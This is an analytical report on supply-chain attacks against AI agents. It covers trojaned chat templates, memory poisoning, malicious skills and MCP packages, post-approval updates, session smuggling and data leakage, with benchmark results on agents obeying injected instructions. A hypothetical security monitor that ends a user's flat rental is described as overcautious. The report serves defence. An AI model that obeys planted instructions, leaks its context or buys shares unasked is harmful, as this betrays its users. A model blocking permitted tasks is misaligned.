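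These are small demonstrations, but a larger test on the AgentDojo benchmark produced similar results. With the trigger, the attacker's goal succeeded in 61% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without it, the goal succeeded in under 1%. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower mainly because its reasoning often covered only the user's task, or because it reached its output limit before acting, and had little to do with caution.

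Defences against prompt injection mostly failed because they guard against text that arrives from outside, and the template adds its text past the point they guard. In a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

A reviewer can extract a template and compare it line by line with the model maker's official version, which will reveal any added lines. But many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack, and a match gives no information about the weights. Fogel and colleagues' poisoned models also passed the automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. An honest publisher could therefore download a poisoned model, build a hotel agent on it and unknowingly list a trojan.

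### Persistent memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a traveller's preferred airline. A malicious hotel component could use the first booking to save a note that changes how the agent handles later ones. Matsuoka separates the input that plants such a note from the input that makes the agent retrieve it, perhaps weeks later, and neither looks very suspicious alone.

A reviewer reading the component's files might see only an instruction to save a preference. The harmful text appears in the assistant's memory after the component runs, so the reviewer has to check there too. The text takes effect when a new task resembles the stored note closely enough for the memory search to return it.

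Matsuoka relays results from several laboratory studies of attacks that poison an agent's memory. AgentPoison reached average success rates above 80% on three kinds of agent with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, and ordinary performance barely changed. MemMorph reached up to 85.9% with three false records. Such attacks require write access to the memory, which a trojaned component may already have. Uninstalling the component or replacing the model does not delete what the component wrote, so the owner has to clear or rebuild the memory.

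### Capability cloaking

A company that hires a remote agent cannot search any of these places. It has only the agent card to compare with what the agent does. Li and colleagues, whose A2ASecBench tests also covered look-alike cards, call a mismatch between the two capability cloaking. If $U_{\text{decl}}$ is the set of abilities on the card and $U_{\text{act}}$ the set the agent really has, cloaking means that

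$$\Delta U = U_{\text{act}} \setminus U_{\text{decl}} \neq \varnothing$$

An agent has hidden abilities if it can do things it does not declare. For example, a hotel agent that declares "search" and "book" but can also forward passport scans to a third party has one hidden ability.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody outside the provider can list $U_{\text{act}}$. It also misses some trojans, such as a hotel agent that uses only its declared abilities to steer every guest to its owner's overpriced hotel.

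Li and colleagues placed one cloaked agent in a system built from the A2A project's official sample code, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave the system ordinary tasks. They report 100% attack success in travel, healthcare and finance. Scores on the ordinary tasks fell as well:

| Field | Score without the cloaked agent | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 |
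| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 |

"Success" meant only that the system did not detect the cloaked agent, not that the agent stole data or took a harmful action. The test agent did not hide its behaviour or wait for a trigger. Its published instructions told it to invent every answer, inflate the numbers at least a hundredfold, and put a banner on each reply stating that all the data was fabricated.

The result therefore shows that the sample system did not react to a remote agent producing labelled nonsense. Li and colleagues describe no component designed to react, so a rate of 100% is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how well a disguised agent would do. A real attacker would also try to avoid the fall in scores, and the skill and template experiments suggest that this is possible.

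### Whether the host agent notices

An agent that follows a malicious skill could also catch it, since it reads the instructions and carries out the steps. Zhuang and colleagues built AgentTrap to measure how often agents do catch such skills. It has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 harmless tasks that check whether an agent refuses too much. Ten of the malicious tasks use unsafe skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills.

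In each task the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary or a spreadsheet. The agent works in a sealed environment that has fake credentials and a simulated network, and its actions are recorded. An attack counts as successful only if the record matches evidence that the researchers specified beforehand. A block counts only if the agent reached the malicious part and then refused, stopped or contained it, so an agent that avoids the attack by luck, because it never opens the malicious file, gets no credit.

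Zhuang and colleagues ran models with a minimal set of tools (the "plain" setup) and inside commercial coding agents. The table gives results for six of the eight models. The last column shows the share of attacks that were blocked, out of all attacks that succeeded or were blocked.

| Model | Setup | Succeeded | Blocked | Other | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 44 | 64% |
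| | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 63 | 4% |
| | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0% |
| | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 | 4% |
| GLM 5.1 | Plain | 73 | 10 | 8 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain | 75 | 5 | 11 | 6% |

Most of these models almost never objected. They finished the user's task and treated the harmful step as part of the procedure. Sonnet was the exception, but it still let 33 of the 91 attacks through in Claude Code.

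Claude Code nearly doubled both the number of attacks Sonnet blocked (from 30 to 56, as Zhuang and colleagues point out) and the number that succeeded, so the share blocked stayed the same. Most likely, Claude Code made Sonnet better at following the skill, so it reached the malicious step more often but was no more likely to block it. Haiku's results show the same pattern with much lower numbers. If this explanation is right, a more capable setup increases exposure to bad skills unless the model's judgement also improves.

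Sonnet resisted few of the harmless tasks, 5 of 50 with the plain tools and none in Claude Code. Agents were best at spotting hidden text and open attempts at prompt injection. They did worst when the attack changed settings, altered system files or misused an MCP connection, all of which resemble normal installation work.

The benchmark balances sixteen types of harm, so its rates do not predict how often a skill from a real registry would succeed. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier.

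### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

If reading the files fails, a buyer can run the agent many times and watch. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears in a share $p$ of tasks, and the buyer runs $n$ independent tests drawn from the same mix of tasks. The chance that every test looks clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A buyer who runs a thousand tests on an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. The formula also assumes that the buyer recognises the harm whenever it occurs. This is optimistic, because the shopping agent above completed every purchase.

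A leaky trigger helps the tester. In the worst case that Tie and colleagues report, the payload fired by accident on 4.2% of requests, and at that rate 100 tests would miss it only 1.4% of the time. (Their requests included near misses, so ordinary tests would probably do less well.)

The larger problem is that $p$ is the chance that a single test triggers the harmful behaviour, and an attacker can make the tests differ from real use. For example, a hotel agent might steal data only from 1 March onwards. For every test in January, $p$ is zero, so the chance of missing the behaviour in $n$ tests is $(1-0)^n = 1$, however large $n$ is. From 1 March, the agent could steal data every time it is used.

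An agent can also target a named customer. For example, it might steal only from employees of a firm called Norwick, who make up one in a thousand of its users. In real use $p$ is again 0.001, but it is zero in tests that never mention Norwick, so running more of those tests won't reveal the theft.

With an installed component, testers can try to set off hidden behaviour by moving the computer's clock forward or filling the test data with real customers' names. But they have to guess which conditions the attacker chose. If a trigger needs particular values in three fields and each field has 50 possible values, there are 125,000 combinations, and testing 1,000 of them covers 0.8%.

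Testers cannot even control the date a remote agent uses, because it runs on the provider's clock. If customers have to log in, the provider can also tell whose account is making each request. It can then serve a reviewer's account honestly, however long the testing lasts, and steal only when Norwick logs in.

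## How an approved agent can turn harmful later

A hidden trigger is present during review, so a reviewer might find it. A publisher can avoid that risk by submitting a harmless agent and changing it after approval. Security researchers describe this as a gap between time of check and time of use. The travel assistant runs whatever version it gets on the day of the booking, which may differ from the one the reviewer examined.

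Suppose the travel company approves a hotel agent on 1 March. By April, any of these changes could have made it unsafe:

- The publisher releases a new version of an installed package, and the assistant downloads it.
- The package stays the same, but it sends the assistant to a web page for instructions, and somebody rewrites the page.
- The hotel agent is remote, and its provider replaces the program on the server.
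- Somebody else gains control by buying the agent, stealing the publisher's account or registering a name that the publisher has abandoned.

Fraudsters have also made voice assistant apps and browser extensions harmful after stores approved them. The evidence on AI agents comes from two real campaigns, several experiments on live marketplaces and a survey of skill listings. All of it concerns installed components, so the claim that remote agents could turn harmful in the same way is inferred from how they work, not from known incidents.

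Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, tested the gap on a prominent, unnamed skill marketplace. The marketplace scanned each skill when first listing it, and again only when the skill passed a popularity threshold. Orca's researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for the scan to finish, and then added malicious instructions to the skill's repository. They also raised its install count to several thousand by sending web requests that the marketplace did not authenticate. Real users installed the altered skill while the listing still showed the clean scan result. The instructions only made each machine send its network address and name to Orca. Orca does not say how many machines were affected.

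### One added line in postmark-mcp

The fake email connector postmark-mcp turned harmful through an ordinary update. Its publisher copied the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub and released it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had not published its server. The early versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put a hidden recipient on every email the assistant sent. The emails still reached their intended readers, so users saw nothing wrong.

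The postmark-mcp package was harmless for only about two days. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version to 17 September. Koi, the security company that exposed the theft, warns of tools that stay harmless for months, and describes postmark-mcp as a tool that developers had come to rely on over fifteen good versions. The version numbers made the package look more established than it was.

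Koi estimated that the publisher was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which fits a package that was online for little more than a week. But download counts include repeat installations and automated copies, and the other figures in the estimate are guesses. Koi also had a product to promote, a gateway that blocks suspicious packages.

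The publisher did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package. Snyk found it gone from npm by 25 September. Copies that were already installed kept sending emails to him until users removed them.

### The documentation page in AIR's experiment

AIR, another security company, showed in June 2026 that an attacker can change what a skill does without updating it. This was an experiment on real users, with a harmless payload. The Hacker News (2026) describes the main steps:

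1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which promised to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. For setup instructions, the skill sent agents to a site with a Google-like name that AIR controlled.
2. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the skills.sh registry, judged the skill safe.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (users' bookmarks, which many people treat as a sign of quality). The collection's maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under their star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
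4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with a page instructing agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The skill's own text contained no malicious line. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the file and its GitHub history. The file instructs the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. These would be reasonable instructions for a new software kit, except that the address was wrong. Hoppe found the file still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

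AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is credible whatever the true number, because the scanners examined only the submitted files. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after a review.

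Many skills depend on outside material, though estimates of their number measure different things. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that draw instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report from Snyk, found that up to 17.7% of ClawHub skills were exposed to third-party content, a broader category.

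A skill can turn harmful even if its publisher is honest, because a link it relies on can die and a stranger can then register the address. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 live skills relying on dead links and registered the addresses itself, which gave it control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia has invested in AIR, and the figures are again AIR's own. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a separate finding by Manifold Security that placeholder domains cited in 349 skills were sending some visitors to scam sites. Placeholder domains are the dummy addresses that programmers use in examples.

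### The Paperclip skills on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a real campaign in which an attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The campaign ran mainly through skills.sh, which Vercel operates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike domain and copies Paperclip's source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. |
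| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository. |
| 11 July | The attacker puts a malicious setup guide in seven folders. The skills reach eighth place on the registry's trending list. |
| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside monitors spot each within two hours. |
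| 30 July | The attacker adds code that starts the theft automatically when someone installs the copied Paperclip software. |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills. |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. |

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in the setup guide, which an agent was supposed to open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and directed the agent to download and run a program. That program searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

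The skill files reported in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* were clean on the registry for only six days, though the article describes the attacker as patient.

By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity warns that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Most likely, people installed the skills as a set and each installation raised every counter. On 11 July, the six trending skills together showed 46,600 installs, almost exactly six times the leading skill's 7,800. Later, several individual skills each stood near 300,000.

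Even 300,000 would overstate the number of victims, because some users installed the skills before 11 July and some agents would never have opened the setup guide. The attacker may also have inflated the counters, as Orca did on its unnamed marketplace, though Zenity reports no sign of this.

Zenity sells security for AI agents. It announced the wider research at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, along with a free tool that runs suspicious skills in a sealed environment (Zenity, 2026).

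### New owners and abandoned names

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists three ways to capture a trusted skill without its owner's consent: taking over the account, stealing its credentials, or claiming an abandoned name. The paper warns, largely from the record of npm and PyPI, that the attacker then inherits the skill's reputation and existing users. Someone who buys a skill inherits them too. An owner may also decide that one theft would earn more than continuing to trade honestly.

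Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, measured the danger from abandoned account names. For most skills, the installation tools of Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, fetch the files from GitHub rather than the marketplace's own servers. They use an address made up of the owner's account name and the repository's name. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but anyone can then register the old account name. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the marketplace's listing leads to the stranger's files.

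Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned account names and typed in the old repository names, without creating the repositories, to see which listings were exposed. GitHub's response showed whether an attacker could have created them. They found seven vulnerable repositories behind 121 skills, 77 on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The affected Skills.sh skills had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could take them, and informed the marketplaces.

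These listings are vulnerable, but they are not known to have been used in attacks. The 121 skills are a tiny share of the 238,180 that the researchers collected. The true number of vulnerable skills is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars.

GitHub protects a repository's name by retiring it if people had copied the repository more than 100 times when the owner renamed the account, according to Security Affairs' *A new Repojacking attack exposed over 4,000 GitHub repositories to hack*. Little-used repositories don't get this protection, and a skill that becomes popular after the rename may not either. In 2023, the security company Checkmarx also found a way around the rule.

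ClawHub avoids most of this risk by hosting skills itself. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that other marketplaces do the same and keep snapshots that nobody can alter. They also found in their survey that 21,800 listed skills had disappeared from the repositories given in their listings, so a listing often doesn't reflect what its repository currently contains.

### Fixing a version

A company can "pin" a component by configuring its assistant to install one approved version and ignore later ones. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft, but someone who first installed it on 18 September would have pinned the harmful version.

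The version also has to cover everything the component loads. Snyk reproduced the settings file for postmark-mcp, which allowed newer releases of all five libraries the package used. A company that locked the version of only the main package could still have received a harmful update to one of those libraries. Similarly, a copy of the Paperclip repository from 8 July would have had clean skill files but malicious code elsewhere.

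Some marketplaces don't let users keep a skill at a fixed version. The update command that Orca tested refreshed every installed skill at once, with no way to hold one back or see what had changed. Orca advises users to lock each skill to a specific commit (a saved state of its repository) where their tools allow it.

Pinning the version would not have stopped AIR, because its skill file was the same before and after the attack. Only the outside page changed. To prevent the attack, the company would have had to review that page and store a copy with the skill, or block the agent from following instructions it fetched from the web.

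### Comparing a hash

A version number is only a label, and on GitHub a publisher can move the label to different files. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents themselves. Suppose the company approves a hotel package $P_0$ and stores its hash, $H(P_0)$. When the assistant later downloads a package $P$, it installs it only if

$$H(P) = H(P_0)$$

Changing a single character in a package produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second package with the same hash if the hash function is modern. A matching hash therefore confirms that the package is the one the company approved, but not that the company was right to approve it.

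Now suppose the hotel agent is remote. On 1 March, the company approves its agent card $C$ and stores $H(C)$. The program on the provider's server takes a booking request $x$ and returns a confirmation $f(x)$. On 1 April, the provider replaces $f$ with a new program $g$, which returns the same confirmation but also sells the guest's passport number:

$$H(C_{\text{April}}) = H(C_{\text{March}}), \qquad g(x) = f(x), \qquad g \neq f$$

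The hash still matches because nobody edited the card, and a signature on the card remains valid for the same reason. Comparing confirmations doesn't help either, since the theft happens on the server and leaves no mark on them. The provider could publish a hash of its program, but the company would normally have no way to confirm that the server was running that program. (Some hardware can attest to what a server runs, but the company would have to find a provider that uses it.)

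Had the hotel agent been an installed package, the same change would have altered its files, and the assistant would have refused the update.

### Asking for approval again

A company that refuses every change will eventually be running outdated software, so someone has to decide which changes to accept. This would have been easy for postmark-mcp. The harmful version added a line with an unfamiliar email address, and a reviewer comparing it with the safe version would probably have asked what the line was for.

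Frequent updates make such careful reading less likely. The publisher of postmark-mcp went from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 in three days. A manager who received an approval request for each release might soon approve them without looking. The company could limit requests to changes that add a network address, a permission or a new instruction. This rule would still have caught the line in postmark-mcp. It would also have caught the Paperclip setup guide if the check had covered every file, not just the main one.

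A new owner should also prompt a fresh review, even if the files are the same. The registry would need to announce the change, and it may not know about a private sale in which the buyer receives the password. Changes to remote agents can also go unannounced. A contract can require the hotel provider to announce changes to its program, but the provider is unlikely to comply if it has started stealing passport numbers.

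### Waiting before an update

A company can also wait a week or two before accepting a new version, in the hope that someone else will find any problem first. Package registries have more experience with such delays. The cases here suggest that the benefit depends heavily on where the component comes from:

| Harmful release | Time until someone noticed | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
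| Fake Paperclip package on PyPI | Less than an hour | Probably |
| Fake Browser Use package on PyPI | Less than two hours | Probably |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 on npm | At most about eight days | Unclear |
| Paperclip skills on skills.sh | About three weeks | No |
| Another skill that Zenity found, with over 250,000 installs | Several months | No |

The same attacker was behind the two PyPI packages and the Paperclip skills. Several outside monitors scan new releases on PyPI and caught the packages quickly, whereas the skills stayed on the trending list for weeks. Delaying installation of a new release helps only if somebody examines it during the delay and the company checks for warnings before installing. Zenity found that both packages were still being downloaded on 26 July, days after the monitors had spotted them.

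Waiting also leaves known flaws open. A company that put off updating LangChain's prompt library, for example, stayed exposed to prompts that redirect model traffic. If $w$ is the number of days a company waits, the delay is worthwhile when

$$p\,D(w)\,L > q\,E(w)\,M$$

On the left, $p$ is the chance that the update is malicious, $D(w)$ is the chance that someone exposes it within $w$ days, and $L$ is the loss if the company installs it. On the right, $q$ is the chance that the update fixes a serious flaw, $E(w)$ is the chance that an attacker uses that flaw against the company during the wait, and $M$ is the resulting loss.

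Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious, waiting a week exposes half of the malicious updates, and the two losses are equal. The left side is then 0.00005 times the loss. If the update is known to repair a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting that week, the right side is 0.01 times the loss, which is 200 times as large, so the company should install the update quickly. If the update only adds a new hotel chain, $q$ is zero and waiting is better.

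AI may be making slow patching more dangerous. Sequoia Capital reports that AIR's founders built an AI system that turned a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library, into a working attack in 21 minutes. It says a typical large company takes about six days to install a patch. This is one demonstration, described by an investor, but it suggests that $E(w)$ can rise within hours of a flaw's publication.

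A company could delay routine updates and install security fixes quickly, but attackers can label a harmful update as an urgent fix. Urgent updates therefore need a fast review in which someone at least reads the changed lines. The company can't choose when the remote hotel agent is updated, because any change, whether a fix or a harmful one, takes effect as soon as the provider installs it on its server.

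## How delegated data leaks through a recruited agent

A dishonest hotel agent can misuse only the data it can get, so the damage depends heavily on what the travel assistant sends. To search for three nights in Lisbon, the hotel agent needs a city, the dates and the number of guests. To book, it also needs a name and a way to take payment. The assistant may hold far more than this, and Reid and colleagues found that agents often forward the whole original context.

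| Delegated data | Does the hotel agent need it? | What it could reveal or allow |
|---|---|---|
| City, dates, number of guests | Yes | Where the traveller will be, and when |
| Guest's name and contact details | To book | Whose trip it is |
| Whole conversation | No | The reason for the trip, the spending limit, colleagues' names |
| Calendar | No | Client meetings, medical appointments |
| Passport details | Rarely before check-in | Identity fraud |
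| Payment token | To book, for one payment | Further charges, if the token permits them |
| Token for the expense system | No | The company's spending records |

If $N$ is the set of data the task needs and $S$ is the set the assistant sends, the unnecessary exposure is

$$E = S \setminus N$$

Sending less data shrinks $E$, but some risk remains even when $E$ is empty. For example, a burglar needs only a name and two dates to learn when someone's home will be unoccupied.

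The best evidence on what outside services request is a survey of real ChatGPT add-ons. Researchers demonstrated the attacks on agents' conversations and access tokens, one of them on a live Google project. None of this evidence documents a criminal listing a remote agent to harvest data.

### Leaks that need no attack

An honest assistant can give away private facts to an honest hotel agent. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to check disclosures before making them, describes three ways this happens. In the hotel case they might look like this:

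- The assistant gives too much detail, for example by explaining that the guest will arrive late because of a hospital appointment.
- The information reaches too many people, perhaps because the assistant pastes the booking notes into a shared calendar entry.
- The assistant leaves out the sensitive fact but includes enough context for the recipient to work it out, such as a request for a room beside a named cancer clinic.

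Even the assistant's clicks can reveal private information. *SPILLage* (2026) studies web agents watched by an observer who can see their actions but cannot read the user's request or alter the website. For example, a hotel site's operator could learn about a disability when the assistant ticks the filter for wheelchair access.

Some private facts become apparent only when the assistant combines its sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines a single harmless agent that combines results from several tools and reaches a sensitive conclusion the task did not require. For example, an assistant might infer from a recurring clinic appointment and a pharmacy receipt that the user takes insulin, then ask the hotel for a fridge to store it.

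The data may also belong to someone other than the user. *GapLeak* (2026) treats disclosure about accompanying travellers, family members and reference contacts as a separate harm, because these people never dealt with the website or agreed to share anything. For example, an employee's permission to send her own passport number does not cover her colleague's.

Telling the assistant to keep information private offers only limited protection. Reid and colleagues report that agents with such instructions still routinely disclose private context while being helpful, for instance by passing on another person's availability or explaining a decision.

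### Keeping or reselling what was properly sent

The hotel agent's provider can keep a copy of every booking after the guest has checked out. It could sell these records to advertisers, or sell the travel dates of a company's sales staff to a competitor. It could also store passport scans carelessly, letting an intruder steal them years later. Checks on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the assistant had good reason to send the name and dates.

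As of June 2025, the A2A protocol specification had no fields for privacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025). The only privacy advice to developers, in the last line of the specification, was to follow privacy law and minimise transfers of sensitive data. This commentary predates version 1.0 of the protocol. But a field for promises about data would not solve the problem, because, as Data Protection Report points out, nothing stops a provider from lying on its agent card.

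### Asking for more than the task needs

A remote agent can also ask for data that the assistant did not plan to send. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant trying to rent a flat. The letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A person could negotiate, or decide that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. The assistant's security monitor ends the transaction, so the data stays safe but the user loses the flat. The paper argues that this shifts the burden of a security failure onto the user. This outcome also gives developers a reason to let such requests through.

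When a remote agent asks for more input through A2A, the task's state indicates only that something is missing, as Louck and colleagues point out in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025). A program that checked only this state therefore could not distinguish a question about twin beds from a demand for a passport number.

The most detailed figures on what data outside services request come from GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Some GPTs contain Actions, which connect them to outside services. An Action is a tool, not an agent, but it sends data to a remote server in much the same way. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected about 119,000 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They used a language model to sort the Actions' descriptions of their inputs into 145 data types.

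Half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Developers other than the GPT's own maker supplied 83% of the Actions. These third-party Actions collected only 6% more data on average than the makers' own.

Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, is an example of unnecessary data collection. Its recipe Action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but its advertising Action received the whole query, including details of the user's health.

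Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of GPTs had Actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. That figure must refer to GPTs with Actions, because only 4.6% of all GPTs had any, so the share of all GPTs was about 0.4%. Most of these credentials were API keys, which a service may request so it can manage the user's account. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected raw passwords. One was a task manager whose stated reason was a login method that does not normally require a password.

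Wu and colleagues found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies, and some of the policy links led to an empty page or a tracking pixel. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a manual check found that about 13% of the gaps their software flagged were false alarms. The study relied on the Actions' descriptions and did not run them, so it shows what data the Actions requested but not what their operators did with it.

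A later study, *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), compares the data an Action collects with the data its stated function calls for. It notes that GPTs ask for consent before contacting an outside service, but users usually don't know which data will be sent or why. Its formula for unwanted collection is too broad because it also counts an Action that collects exactly what it needs. The set $E$ above contains only the extra data, so it avoids this problem.

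### Clarifying questions and session smuggling

A dishonest agent can ask small questions that all seem relevant to the job, rather than demand bank records outright and risk alarming the assistant. Reid and colleagues warn that such leaks build up over several messages, and that the other side can learn from what an agent refuses or concedes.

Suppose the company's nightly limit is a whole number of euros from 100 to 227, which gives 128 possibilities. The hotel agent repeatedly asks whether the assistant would accept a room at a certain price, choosing each price to halve the remaining range. Since $2^7 = 128$, seven honest answers reveal the exact limit, even if the assistant has been told never to state it. The hotel agent can then price its rooms just below the limit.

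Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an attack on this principle and named it agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents hold a long conversation in which both remember what came before. In the attack, a malicious remote agent accepts a normal request, slips extra questions or instructions into the conversation, then returns the expected answer.

The test system had a financial assistant, which served the user, and a malicious research assistant. The user first asked the financial assistant to retrieve an investment portfolio and profile, then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its conversation history, its system instructions, and the names and input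 formats of its tools. The research assistant then delivered the news. The extra exchange filled 17 rows of the financial assistant's log, but in an ordinary chat window the user would see only the briefing.

In a second test, the research assistant sent "processing requirements" along with the news, and the financial assistant obeyed them by using its trading tool to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. This attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's tools, which the first test revealed.

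Unit 42 reports no success rate, so the tests show only that the attack can work. It found no flaw in A2A and argues that the same trick could work wherever agents trust each other and remember a conversation. In a simpler experiment, Louck and colleagues told one agent to keep some information secret and built a second agent to extract it. The second agent succeeded without any advanced technique.

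Newer models may resist better. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026) describes 1,440 trials at Ariel University in which a payment service's description contained a malicious instruction. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed every time and GPT-4o obeyed 68% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, also never obeyed, so age and size do not fully explain the difference. A fixed instruction is probably easier to resist than an agent that adapts its questions to each answer.

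When Unit 42 published the technique, it had not seen anyone use it in a real attack, and that does not appear to have changed. The November 2026 Unit 42 report *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who run their own AI agents to automate break-ins, which is a different danger from a hired agent that manipulates its customer.

### Passing the work to further agents

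The hotel agent may recruit other agents. It could send the dates to a price-comparison agent and the passport scan to an identity-checking agent, and each of those could recruit more. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that users may know only their own orchestrator, while agents further down the chain may be unable to identify the user. If the employee later wants her passport scan deleted, she may not know whom to ask, and the company holding it may not know that her request concerns its copy.

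Each extra recipient also adds risk. If each of five recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking the data, the chance that at least one leaks it is $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10%.

GPTs already had a mild form of this problem in 2024. Wu and colleagues found two Actions, from Zapier and JustPaid, that could load other Actions while running. About one in eleven GPTs with Actions had more than one. All the Actions in a GPT shared a context, so one Action could obtain data the user had meant for another. ChatGPT's interface did not show which Actions a GPT contained.

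A company that appears in many chains can also combine what it learns from each. One advertising Action, AdIntelli, was in 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions and received keywords from users' conversations, so it could track a user across GPTs. Similarly, an advertising service behind several travel agents could combine a user's hotel, flight and restaurant bookings.

### Reusing an access token

An access token is a string that a program presents in place of a password. In many systems, anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires. If the assistant gives the hotel agent a token for the expense system to file one receipt, the agent may be able to read every other receipt too.

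Louck and colleagues identify four weaknesses in how A2A handled sensitive data in 2025: tokens could last too long, tokens could grant too much access, payments lacked strong checks of the customer's identity, and there was no step for asking the user's consent. In their example, an agent booking a holiday gets access to the user's full calendar and a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. An agent that finished the booking at noon could therefore still read the calendar or attempt another charge that evening.

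Excessive permissions also occur outside AI. A study by Dimova and colleagues, cited by Louck and colleagues, found that 18.5% of websites' deployments of OAuth, a common system for granting tokens, requested access they did not need. Tighter token limits would reduce the harm but would not protect data the agent had already copied.

A token can also leak by accident. The Ariel University study that Antipov describes found 33 flaws in three platforms for commerce between agents. One of them, CoralOS, put an agent's secret in the web addresses of its requests, which often end up in server logs where other people may read them. The sample code for AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, wrote payment tokens to diagnostic logs. It could also accept a single-use token twice if two requests presented it at almost the same moment, because both may pass the check before the system marks the token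 as spent. A better language model would not fix these flaws, because they are in ordinary code. The researcher reported the flaws to the developers in July 2026, and the report mentions no thefts that used them.

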